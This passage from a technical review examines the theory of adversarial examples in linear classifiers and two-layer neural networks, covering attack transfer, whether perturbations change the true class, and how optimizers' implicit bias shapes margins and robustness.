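When g is very small, the direction still transfers but a small attack may not. In the 100-point example, a move of just over 0.995 along the SVM's direction fools the SVM on every point. The nearest-centroid classifier also separates these points, but fooling it on most of them takes a move of 98.5 in that direction. Charles and colleagues state that for any training set, one fixed step size works against every separating classifier at every point. This is false, and it does not follow from their theorem.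 A counterexample has positive points at (0, 1) and (100, 1) and a negative point at (0, −1). The SVM's direction is (0, 1), and the classifier with weights (1, t) and no intercept separates the points for every t > 0. Moving (100, 1) past that classifier's boundary along the SVM's direction takes a step of more than 100/t, which grows without limit as t shrinks.

Charles and colleagues extend the theorem to two classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source. If both classify most points correctly and with some confidence, and the samples are large enough, then they classify a large set of points correctly in common. The hard-margin SVM for that set gives an adversarial direction for both classifiers. This helps to explain why Biggio and colleagues' attacker could evade an SVM by using a substitute classifier trained on only 100 files.

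Transfer between linear classifiers is not by itself evidence of non-robust features. Tanay and Griffin's half-black, half-white images have no non-robust features when no noise is added, yet moving an image far enough in the SVM's adversarial direction fools every linear classifier that separates the two classes. Fooling the SVM itself on these images takes a large, plainly visible change.

Charles and colleagues trained 50 SVMs and 50 neural networks, each on 10,000 randomly chosen MNIST images. Adversarial examples made for one SVM often fooled the others. Examples made for the networks fooled SVMs far more often than random noise did, but examples made for SVMs fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise did.

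## Whether the perturbation changes the true class

An attack reveals a fault in a classifier only if the input's true class stays the same. If an attack changes an image of a 3 into a 7, an SVM that classifies it as a 7 is correct. Researchers disagree about whether the errors they have induced in linear classifiers meet this condition.

### Visible changes to handwritten digits

Tanay and Griffin doubt that the best-known examples on MNIST are really adversarial. They compare the perturbations that fool logistic regression on 3s and 7s with those that fool GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on photographs. The changes to the digits are plain to see and form broad, smooth patches, while those to the photographs are invisible and look like noise. Tanay and Griffin think a person would readily connect the pattern in the digits with the difference between a 3 and a 7, because the weights look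 much like the average 3 minus the average 7. Goodfellow and colleagues had said a person would not. Tanay and Griffin find it hardly surprising that adding enough of the difference between the averages to a digit changes the classifier's answer, and they do not think this helps explain why deep networks fail on changes nobody can see.

The opposing argument is that people still recognize the original class. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) notes that the image Biggio and colleagues used to fool an SVM is obviously a 3 to human observers. *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes a software library for such attacks, repeats the demonstration and also shows the altered 3 when it first crosses the decision boundary, at which point it has changed less than the final image.

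Distances also suggest that the perturbation does not change the true class. In Fawzi and colleagues' experiment on 4s and 5s, the linear SVM's boundary was on average only a ninth as far from an image as the nearest real example of the other digit. A visible perturbation can therefore still be adversarial. Tanay and Griffin partly concede this in their conclusion, saying that such perturbations correspond only to the best linear features separating the classes, not to the true ones.

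Their objection also depends on strong regularization. The weights they show as resembling the class means come from SVMs with an error rate of 2.7%, and they note that less regularization gives better accuracy. Their weakly regularized SVMs are also linear, and the faint, noise-like changes that fooled them are clearly adversarial examples.

In security applications, a perturbation can be visible as long as the sample stays malicious. Extra keywords in a malicious PDF file, for example, can be obvious because they leave the file malicious. Biggio and colleagues choose the distance to reflect the attacker's effort or costs. A spammer, for instance, can change only a limited number of words before the message loses its meaning.

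### Two ways to define the true class

Petersen and Zech include the true class in their definition of an adversarial example. They assume a ground-truth classifier that represents how a person would label any input, including images that appear in no data set. It may also reject an input as nonsense. A perturbed input is an adversarial example if it is close to the original, has the same true class, and is misclassified even though the original was classified correctly.

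Suppose the model and the true classifier are both linear without intercepts, x lies at distance D from the model's boundary, and the angle between the two weight vectors is θ. The shortest attack moves x by D, but only D·cos θ toward the true boundary. The true class therefore stays the same if x is further than D·cos θ from the true boundary. This always holds when x is further from the true boundary than from the model's. It can also hold when x is closer to the true boundary, provided the two boundaries are badly aligned.

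The definition does not specify what makes a class true, and this can determine whether a classifier has adversarial examples. In the previous section's example of 10,000 weak inputs, an attack gave each class the other's original distribution. If the true class is whichever is more probable given the inputs, the classifier that averages them is always right, so it has no adversarial examples. If the true class is a fact about the object that produced the inputs, the attack does not change it, and the same classifier is almost always wrong on the attacked inputs.

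For images, too, the norm of a perturbation is not enough to determine whether the true class has changed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies the opposite kind of attack, which makes a small change to alter the digit that people see. Forty people each labelled 100 MNIST digits, half of them unmodified. On the images where people's labels did change, the models that best resisted ordinary attacks tended to agree with people less often, because they had learned to ignore changes that altered the digit.

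### Attacks perpendicular to the true weights

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate the two kinds of change mathematically. One linear classifier, with weights w*, generates the labels, and another, with weights w, is the model under attack. A consistent attack is a perturbation r, of size at most ε, that flips the model's answer but leaves the true score w*·x unchanged, so r must be perpendicular to w*.

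Because r is perpendicular to w*, subtracting any multiple of w* from w makes no difference to the change in score, w·r. The attacker can thus achieve no more than the smallest dual norm that such a subtraction leaves. Vilucchio and colleagues prove that a consistent attack exists exactly when

ε·(smallest dual norm of w − ν·w*, over all numbers ν) ≥ |w·x|.

Dividing |w·x| by the quantity in brackets gives a new margin, the smallest size at which a consistent attack works. For the Euclidean norm, that quantity is the length of the part of w perpendicular to w*, the model's misaligned part, so the new margin is the ordinary margin divided by sin θ.

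For example, let the true weights be (1, 0), the model's weights (0.6, 0.8) and the input (1, 0). The model's score is 0.6 and its weights have length 1, so the smallest unrestricted attack has length 0.6. A consistent attack may change only the second coordinate, whose weight is 0.8, so the smallest one has length 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and moves the input to (1, −0.75). If we measure size by the largest change to any coordinate, the smallest unrestricted attack has size 0.43, but the smallest consistent one still has size 0.75.

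The unrestricted attack in this example ends at (0.64, −0.48). The true score falls from 1 to 0.64 but stays positive, so the true class does not change. Keeping the score fixed is a stricter condition than keeping the class fixed, so Vilucchio and colleagues treat their measure as a lower bound on a model's vulnerability to attacks that preserve the class. The usual measure, which allows every perturbation, is an upper bound.

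The two limits can be very far apart. Suppose the inputs are d independent, normally distributed numbers with variance 1/d, so that a typical input has length 1. The share of inputs that a consistent Euclidean attack can flip is then

2Φ(ε·√d·sin θ) − 1,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For an unrestricted attack, sin θ drops out of the formula. The table applies both versions to 784 inputs and ε = 0.1. The correlation is the cosine of θ.

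| Correlation of the model with the truth | Error rate | Flipped by a consistent attack | Flipped by an unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 99.5% |
| 0.999 | 1.4% | 10% | 99.5% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 31% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 78% | 99.5% |

The first row is the true classifier. Almost all inputs lie within 0.1 of its boundary, so it scores as badly as the others on the usual measure, although every attack that flips its answer also flips the true class. The model in the third row is right 95.5% of the time but has a real weakness on nearly a third of inputs. Some of those flips correct a mistake. If we count only answers that go from right to wrong, the figures for the last two rows are about 26% and 63%. Vilucchio and colleagues define a separate measure for these cases, the consistent boundary error.

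The location of the misaligned part matters too. If inputs vary little in the directions where it lies, it adds little to the spread of the model's scores, but an attacker can use it just as well. Vilucchio and colleagues find that such a model is more vulnerable than one whose misaligned part lies in directions of high variance. Tanay and Griffin call this danger boundary tilting.

### More data, robust training and more features

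A learner can align its weights more closely with the true weights, but usually not perfectly. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that even the best possible estimate from n training points has an error rate that shrinks only in proportion to d/n, so some inputs always remain open to consistent attacks. Exact recovery is possible in special cases, such as when the true weights are sparse. For the input distribution considered here, the error rate is θ/π, so the angle shrinks at the same rate. Keeping ε·√d·sin θ small at a fixed ε therefore requires n to grow faster than d^1.5, whereas ordinary accuracy only requires n to grow faster than d.

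Vilucchio and colleagues also calculate what robust training achieves when the training attack and weight penalty are both set optimally. Ordinary robust error and consistent robust error are about equal when data are scarce, and both fall as n/d rises, but the consistent error falls faster. This fits the geometry, since the weight vector of a model that has learned almost nothing is nearly perpendicular to the true one, and so almost entirely misaligned. More data reduces the misaligned part, but an unrestricted attack can also use the aligned part.

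Robust training does not check whether a perturbation preserves the true class. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* notes that in noiseless linear regression, training only against consistent perturbations would amount to giving the learner the true direction. In practice, training attacks are not restricted in this way, so some perturbed inputs are given wrong labels. For example, if the true class is the sign of one standard normal feature, changing that feature by up to 0.1 can alter the class for 8% of inputs.

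The same paper tests its classifiers with consistent attacks, so the harm it finds from fitting every training point cannot come from test attacks that change the true class. Its analysis of linear regression suggests that, when there are many more input variables than training points, a stronger weight penalty shrinks the misaligned part of the weights faster than it damages the aligned part. Error under consistent attack counts misalignment more heavily than damage to the aligned part, whereas ordinary error counts the two equally.

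The effect of adding features is less clear-cut. Vilucchio and colleagues study a model in which d hidden variables determine the class, the classifier sees p noisy features, and the attacker changes the hidden variables. Extra features can protect the classifier because some of its weight falls on directions that the attacker cannot reach through the hidden variables. As p grows over the range they plot, the classifier makes fewer total errors under attack (consistent robust error), but the attack turns slightly more of its correct answers into errors (consistent boundary error).

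When p becomes extremely large compared with n, both trends reverse. The model's correlation with the truth then approaches zero, so it is close to guessing and makes fewer correct predictions that a perturbation could change. A falling boundary error therefore doesn't show that the model is safe.

They checked these predictions on 0s and 1s from MNIST and on two kinds of footwear from Fashion-MNIST. The boundary error rose with the number of features, while the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of data. Because a consistent attack requires known true weights, they used a linear SVM trained on transformed images as the ground truth. The results therefore support the mathematics but do not measure how often an attack on a digit classifier changes what a person sees.

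### A separate limit on movement along the signal

Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, allow the perturbation to move a point some way towards the other class. Their data consist of two normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ and the same standard deviation σ in every direction, and the signal direction is the line through the means. A strong adversarial example changes the model's prediction with a perturbation of length at most ε, of which at most δ lies along the signal direction. Setting δ to zero would give a consistent attack.

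Let θ be the angle between the model's weights and the signal direction, and let the boundary pass midway between the means. The typical distance from an input to the boundary is ‖μ‖·cos θ. An ordinary attack reduces this by ε. If δ is less than ε·cos θ, a strong attack reduces it by

g = δ·cos θ + √(ε² − δ²)·sin θ,

and the share of inputs that the model gets wrong, either before or after the attack, is

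1 − Φ((‖μ‖·cos θ − g)/σ).

For ordinary attacks, ε replaces g. (The paper's simplified formula for ordinary attacks also multiplies ε by cos θ, which does not follow from its general formula.)

They tested the formulas on linear SVMs with 361 inputs, which they display as images of 19 × 19 pixels. Only the central pixel carried any signal. They trained on 4,000 points, tested on 1,000, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. The measured rates agreed closely with the formulas. The SVM classified well once ‖μ‖/σ exceeded 2, but it resisted either kind of attack only at much larger values.

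In one of their settings, ‖μ‖ = 4, σ = 1, ε = 5.7 and δ = 1.2. Random noise of length 5.7 hardly changes how an image in this setting looks. The table gives the rates calculated from their formulas, one of which is a limiting formula for the SVM's angle.

| Classifier | Angle to the signal | Errors without attack | Errors under strong attack | Errors under ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0° | 0.003% | 0.3% | 96% |
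| Linear SVM | 24° | 0.01% | 40% | 98% |

The SVM here is probably hard-margin, since the same formula gives it a minimum margin of about 2, wide enough that the software's default of C = 1 should not affect the solution. It is almost as accurate as the ideal classifier and does about as well under ordinary attack, but it does far worse under strong attack. The angle has to shrink faster than 1/√d for the SVM to approach the ideal rate under strong attack, but it only has to approach zero for the SVM to approach the ideal accuracy.

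Shi and Ding reduced the angle crudely, by keeping the SVM's ten largest weights and setting the rest to zero. This brought errors under strong attack close to the ideal rate, but it failed when they spread the same signal equally over all 361 inputs. The two problems differ only in the choice of coordinates, so the improvement came from the correct assumption that few inputs mattered.

They conclude that ordinary adversarial examples are hard to avoid but should not be a concern in practice. As an illustration, they alter an MNIST image of a 1 in two ways, each with a change of length about 2.3. One change makes a network misclassify the image. They drew the other by hand, and a person would no longer call the result a 1. A classifier that withstood every change of that length would have to classify both images as a 1.

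That is a good argument against demanding robustness at any fixed length, but the conclusion is too broad for security applications. A spammer who adds words typical of legitimate email moves the message along the signal direction, possibly a long way, and the message is still spam. Limiting δ would exclude that attack from the count. The limit makes sense where the features determine the class, as in Shi and Ding's simulated data, or where a person judges the class from the same image.

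### Two failures in one distance

The margin account measures vulnerability by the distance to the model's boundary, which can be short for two reasons. The input may be close to the true boundary, so that even a perfect classifier would change its output nearby. Or the model's boundary may be wrongly oriented and pass close to inputs whose class is clear, which is the only one of the two problems that training can correct.

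The average margin is a poor measure of the second fault because it varies with cos θ, while the scope for consistent attacks varies with sin θ. At a correlation of 0.99 in Shi and Ding's setting, the average margin is only 1% below its maximum, but the misaligned part of the weight vector is 14% of the vector's length. Their SVM at 24° has an average margin 9% below the ideal, and its errors under strong attack rise from 0.3% to 40%.

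The gradient-norm account has the same gap. For a linear classifier, the gradient is w, and its norm includes the part aligned with real differences between the classes, which the classifier needs to tell them apart. Shrinking the whole gradient doesn't change the ratio of this part to the rest.

For handwritten digits, nobody knows the true direction, and a single direction may not be enough to describe what makes an image a 3. Tanay and Griffin's experiments still suggest that both failures occur in SVMs, the first mainly under strong regularization and the second mainly under weak regularization. Measuring how often each failure occurs would require asking people to label the altered images, as the MNIST study with 40 people did. Neither Tanay and Griffin nor Biggio and colleagues report such a test for their SVMs.

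## Whether the result carries over to neural networks

For a linear classifier whose lowest training score is fixed, smaller weights mean a larger minimum margin. In a neural network, the gradient of the score with respect to the input depends on products of weights from different layers and on which neurons are active. Gradient descent still tends towards a maximum margin, but this margin is not the distance from an input to the boundary.

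### A margin in the space of parameters

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by c > 0 multiplies every score by c^L, for some fixed L. A linear classifier without an intercept is homogeneous with L = 1. A two-layer ReLU network has the score

N(x) = v₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + v₂·max(0, w₂·x + b₂) + …

and is homogeneous with L = 2, because every term multiplies an output weight v by first-layer parameters.

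Lyu and Li in 2019, and Ji and Telgarsky in 2020, extended the theorem of Soudry and colleagues to homogeneous ReLU networks with logistic or exponential loss. They assume gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the loss is low enough that every training point is on its correct side, the parameters θ grow without limit, and their direction converges to a KKT point of the problem

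minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y·N(x) ≥ 1 for every training point.

For a linear classifier, this is the hard-margin SVM. A KKT point satisfies the first-order (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions for a solution. These require θ to be a combination, with nonnegative coefficients, of the gradients of y·N(x) with respect to the parameters, one for each training point. Only points with y·N(x) = 1 can have positive coefficients, and these points play the role of support vectors.

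The SVM problem is convex, so its KKT point is the solution. The network problem is generally not convex, and Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) note in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that a KKT point may not even be a local optimum.

The parameter margin in this problem is the lowest training score divided by ‖θ‖^L. In a two-layer network, the gradient with respect to the input is a sum of terms v·w, so its length is at most ‖θ‖²/2. An input with a score of 1 therefore lies at least 2/‖θ‖² from the boundary. Maximizing the parameter margin maximizes this guaranteed distance, but the actual distance can be far larger.

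### Smaller parameters and a closer boundary

Vardi and colleagues give an example with d training points in d dimensions. Point i has the value √d in coordinate i and zero elsewhere, and half the points belong to each class. With d = 784, every point has length 28.

One comparison uses two networks, each with one neuron per training point. In the first, each neuron becomes active only when its coordinate exceeds a threshold of 14, so a perturbation shorter than 14 affects only one neuron. In the second, the neurons have no threshold, so each training point sits on the edge of the region where every other neuron becomes active. An attacker can therefore slightly raise all 392 coordinates of the opposite class at once.

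The table adds a merged network with one neuron per class. All three networks give every training point a score of exactly 1 on the side of its own class. Scaling a neuron's output weight up and its other parameters down by the same factor leaves its output unchanged, so the table uses the scaling that minimizes ‖θ‖².

| Network | ‖θ‖² | Guaranteed distance | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per point, with thresholds | 1,572 | 0.001 | 14 |
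| One neuron per point, no thresholds | 56 | 0.04 | 1.41 |
| One neuron per class | 2.83 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

As the parameters shrink, the guarantee improves but the true distance falls. The hard-margin SVM on these points also has a distance of 1, the largest possible for a flat boundary. The merged network has by far the largest parameter margin of the three, but it is no more robust than a linear classifier.

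### A theorem about two-layer networks

Vardi and colleagues prove that gradient flow has this weakness on any training set whose points are nearly orthogonal. Suppose there are m training points of length √d, and let p be the largest absolute inner product between two of them. The theorem requires

m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)).

Then, for every two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point, there is one perturbation that works on the whole training set:

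z = η·(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_m·x_m), with η > 0.

Subtracting z from any positive example lowers its score from 1 to −1 or below, and adding z to any negative example raises its score from −1 to 1 or above. The length of z is at most proportional to √(d/m)/c, where c is the smaller class's share of the points.

A robust network exists for the same data. If no inner product between two different data points exceeds a·d in absolute value, for some a < 1, a network with one thresholded neuron per point withstands every perturbation of length up to (1 − a)·√d/4. If m grows in proportion to d while p stays bounded, a perturbation of constant length is enough to attack the trained network, while the length the robust network can withstand grows like √d. For about √d/log d randomly drawn points, the length needed to attack the trained network grows roughly like d^(1/4), which is still much slower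 than √d.

The proof starts from the KKT conditions, which make each neuron's weight vector a combination of training points:

w = v·(λ₁y₁s₁x₁ + λ₂y₂s₂x₂ + …).

Here v is the neuron's output weight, no λ is negative, and sᵢ is 1 if the neuron is active on xᵢ and 0 if it is inactive (or anything in between at the threshold). The argument for a positive example has three steps:

1. Every training point scores exactly 1 on its own side. If one scored more, its λ would be zero, and its score would have to come from other points that are nearly orthogonal to it. Some other point would then need such a large λ that it too would score above 1, which would force that λ to be zero.
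2. Subtracting z never raises the input to a neuron with a positive output weight. Near-orthogonality ensures that w·z has the same sign as v.
3. Subtracting z raises the input to the neurons with negative output weights. Some of these may start out inactive, but near-orthogonality limits how far they are below their thresholds. The first part of the move brings them all to their thresholds, and the rest lowers the score. Because these neurons have to give the negative examples a score of −1, their weights can't all be tiny, so a short move is enough to lower the score by 2.

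The perturbation doesn't depend on the network's width, its starting weights or which KKT point training reaches, so it transfers between all such networks. If the points are exactly orthogonal and the classes equally large, z also points along the hard-margin SVM's weight vector, which in this case coincides with the difference between the class means. On MNIST, however, Charles and colleagues saw little transfer from SVMs to networks, probably because the digits are too far from orthogonal for the prediction to hold.

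The theorem severely limits the number of training points. With 784 inputs, it allows at most 261, even if the points are exactly orthogonal. Two random points of length 28 typically have an inner product of about 28, which reduces the limit to nine or fewer. Vardi and colleagues partly avoid this limit with a version in which only the points that score exactly 1 have to meet the conditions.

Their experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. They trained two-layer networks with d inputs, where d ranged from 100 to 1,000, on up to d^1.5 random points with random labels (about 31,600 points when d is 1,000). In every setting, at least 92% of the points had scores within 10% of the lowest, and one perturbation much shorter than √d changed the classification of all these points. In a separate test, networks with 100 to 8,000 neurons were about equally vulnerable.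 Because random labels contain no pattern to learn, these experiments don't show what happens on points outside the training set.

### Clustered data and new inputs

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new inputs. The data form k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. The training set must be large enough to contain examples from every cluster, but the training points need not be nearly orthogonal to one another.

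They prove that every two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point classifies almost all new inputs correctly, however many neurons it has. They also prove that a single perturbation of length at most proportional to √(d/k) flips almost all of these predictions, provided neither class has too small a share of the clusters. A two-layer network with one thresholded neuron per cluster is also accurate and withstands perturbations of length up to √d/8.

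Frei and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the network with a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. The trained network isn't linear, but like the linear classifier it is sensitive to changes towards any of the k centres. The robust network is sensitive to only one of them near a typical input.

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs (d) and 25 tight clusters (k) whose centres are exactly orthogonal, and so 141 apart. The linear classifier's boundary is 20 from each centre, and the robust network's is 50. The theorem gives the trained network's distance only up to a constant, but that distance varies with d and k in the same way as the linear classifier's.

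For classes of equal size, √(d/k) is also half the distance between the class means. This is the largest average margin a linear classifier can have, as in the bound by Fawzi and colleagues. The network can learn a curved boundary, but after training it is only about as robust as a linear classifier. On tight clusters, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point is just as accurate as the network and much more robust.

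These networks are vulnerable because of the solution that training selects. Accuracy doesn't require the vulnerability, unlike in the example by Tsipras and colleagues, because a network that is both accurate and robust exists. The vulnerability also doesn't come from fitting noise at the expense of accuracy.

### A different activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that a different activation function can reverse this result. They study K subclasses grouped into two classes, with orthogonal centres of length 1, and replace the ReLU with

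max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ReLU's output by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power p − 1, so the neuron responds much less to inputs that don't point in the direction of w.

They compare a classifier that has one ReLU neuron per class, pointing along the average of that class's subclass centres, with one that has a neuron per subclass and p of at least 2. Both are accurate when the clusters are tight enough. A typical input lies about 1/√K from the first classifier's boundary, where K is the number of subclasses, and about 0.71 from the second's, regardless of K. Increasing the number of subclasses from ten to a hundred reduces the first distance from 0.32 to 0.10.

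Min and Vidal prove these facts about the two constructed classifiers, but only conjecture that training finds these classifiers. According to the conjecture, a network that starts from very small weights learns the class averages if p = 1 and the individual subclasses if p is at least 3 but not too large. They also prove a related result about how neurons change direction early in training, for a simplified training set that contains only the subclass centres.

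The network is homogeneous with L = 2 for every p, so its parameter margin has the same definition throughout. The best solution changes, however. To show why, the table gives the smallest ‖θ‖² for each arrangement when each class has five subclasses and every centre must score 1 on its own side.

| Exponent p | One neuron per class | One neuron per subclass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
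| 3 | 44.7 | 20 |

A neuron that points along a class average is at an angle to every centre in its class, which weakens its response to each. With p = 1, this is outweighed by the fact that one neuron responds to all five subclasses. With p = 3, the response at that angle is so weak that using five separate neurons, one for each subclass, requires smaller parameters. The fragile arrangement therefore has the larger parameter margin for an ordinary ReLU (p = 1), while the robust one has the larger margin for p = 3.

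In experiments with 1,000 inputs and ten subclasses, trained networks came close to the predicted classifiers, and the network with p = 3 was much more robust. Min and Vidal also trained networks to tell even from odd MNIST digits, where each digit is a natural subclass. Robustness to small changes in every pixel rose with p, and accuracy on unaltered digits was slightly higher than with ReLUs. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement.

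According to Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, the same two researchers proved in 2025 that gradient flow finds robust solutions of this kind on clustered data. The activation function can therefore determine whether maximizing the parameter margin helps or harms robustness.

### How fast the boundary reaches its best position

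Smorodinsky and colleagues ask how long ordinary gradient descent, with steps of a fixed size, takes to reach a robust solution that gradient flow finds in the limit. They use a very small network with one input and two neurons,

N(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂),

and two training points, a negative one at −1 and a positive one at 1. The best boundary is at 0, which gives both points a margin of 1. They prove that, once the loss is low enough for both points to be on their correct sides, the minimum margin approaches 1 from almost every starting point, but the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t after t steps.

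Late in training, the boundary lies at

x = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero. The denominator grows like log t. Linear classifiers were already known to converge this slowly, but Smorodinsky and colleagues say theirs is the first such lower bound for the input-space margin of a nonlinear model.

They call this rate "prohibitively slow", but the remaining gap can be small. Suppose the biases start at zero, w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.2 and the step size is 0.3, which puts the boundary in the best position at the start. By their update formulas, training moves it about 0.21 away and then slowly back, to about 0.09 after a million steps and 0.05 after a trillion. The margin after a million steps is about 0.91, which is already close to the maximum, although reaching 0.99 would take more than a trillion steps. In the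 cluster example above, the gap between the linear boundary and a robust one is a factor of 2.5, and it grows with the number of clusters. Which solution training approaches therefore probably matters more than the last few percent of convergence.

### The optimizer chooses the norm

The network problem uses the Euclidean norm of the parameters because the network is trained by gradient descent. Other optimizers lead to other norms. Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size, and the norm used to measure step size is also the norm of the parameters in the resulting margin.

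Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove this for several optimizers with momentum, which average recent gradients:

| Optimizer | Measure of parameter size in the margin |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | Euclidean norm |
| Signum, which uses only the signs of the averaged gradients | Largest absolute parameter |
| Adam | Largest absolute parameter |
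| Muon | Largest factor by which any weight matrix can stretch a vector |

Two-layer networks were trained to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images. Gradient descent reached the largest margin when the size of the parameters was measured by their Euclidean norm, Signum and Adam when it was measured by the largest absolute parameter, and Muon when it was measured by how much the weight matrices can stretch a vector. The theorems assume that the learning rate shrinks quickly, that the direction of the parameters converges, and that the activation function is smooth, like the squared ReLU. The experiments gave similar results with ordinary ReLUs, which are not smooth.

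Adam's margin is the score divided by the largest absolute weight. For a linear classifier, the distance formula implies that this margin protects against perturbations measured by the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates, not by the largest change.

The earlier example has training points x and −x, where x has one strong input of 1 and 1,000 weak inputs of 0.05. The table gives the distance from either training point to the boundary in each norm, for the classifier that maximizes each margin.

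| Measure of weight size | Sum of changes | Euclidean length | Change in every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 51 | 1.61 | 0.05 |
| Euclidean norm (the SVM) | 3.5 | 1.87 | 0.07 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Keeping the largest weight small gives all 1,001 inputs equal weight. An attacker then has to make changes that add up to 51, but changing every input by about 0.05 is enough. Against an attack that changes every input slightly, the classifier Adam converges to is slightly weaker than the SVM.

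A linear classifier trained with Adam may not stay near this limit. In practice, Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small stability constant, often 10⁻⁸. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) proves that if this constant is small enough, Adam first comes close to the largest margin relative to the largest weight. Once the gradients are much smaller than the constant, Adam's steps resemble those of gradient descent, and the classifier eventually turns towards the hard-margin SVM.

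The second phase takes far longer than the first. If the step size shrinks like 1/√t, the first phase ends after a number of steps proportional to the square of log(1/ε), where ε is the stability constant. If different classifiers maximise the two margins, getting closer to the SVM's margin by a fixed amount takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. By then the weight vector is long and grows very slowly, so its direction hardly changes. This may help explain why Adam had not reached the maximum-margin solution in the experiment by Soudry and colleagues.

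For deeper networks, the learning-rate schedule matters as well. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) study Adam without the stability constant. With a constant learning rate and more than two layers, this version of Adam maximizes a Euclidean margin that weights each parameter separately, and these weights depend on the gradients earlier in training. For deep linear networks, they prove that no fixed norm describes the outcome of every training run.

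None of these results for networks establishes how close the boundary is to an input. The norms apply to parameters in every layer, so the distance formula no longer links them to protection against a particular attack. Gronich and Vardi leave the consequences for robustness open.

### Where trained networks depart from the theory

On nearly orthogonal clusters, attacks on an SVM and on a two-layer ReLU network point in about the same direction, and they scale in the same way. The SVM is less useful for explaining why the network fails, because no other flat boundary stays further from its nearest training point than the SVM's, whereas the network could have been much more robust with different parameters. An SVM's vulnerability therefore does not show that a network has to be vulnerable on the same data.

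Real images probably don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. With 784 inputs, even tight clusters with exactly orthogonal centres meet Frei and colleagues' conditions only if there are at most two clusters, and the robust network then has little advantage. The theorem becomes informative only with many more inputs. Real data does have some of the assumed structure, however. Min and Vidal subtracted the average MNIST image from each image and found that images of the same digit tend to be strongly correlated, while images of different digits have a small or negative correlation.

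The proofs of vulnerability also cover only two-layer networks. Lyu and Li's theorem applies to deeper networks if they are homogeneous, but ordinary bias terms beyond the first layer make a network non-homogeneous. *ImpMIA* (2025), which uses the KKT conditions to detect whether an example was in a network's training set, reports that they are useful in practice for other architectures too. It also derives the same final equations for training with weight decay. This suggests that the conditions describe many trained networks reasonably well, but it doesn't show that those networks are vulnerable for the reason Vardi and colleagues give.

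Finally, practical training may never get close to the limit that the theory describes. To get close to a KKT point, Vardi and colleagues kept raising the learning rate until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. Wu and Yu, and Mickisch and colleagues, found that the average distance to the boundary fell during training, but their experiments concern much earlier stages. Convergence to a KKT point does not explain that fall, because a network can approach the same point whether its boundary moves towards typical images or away from them.
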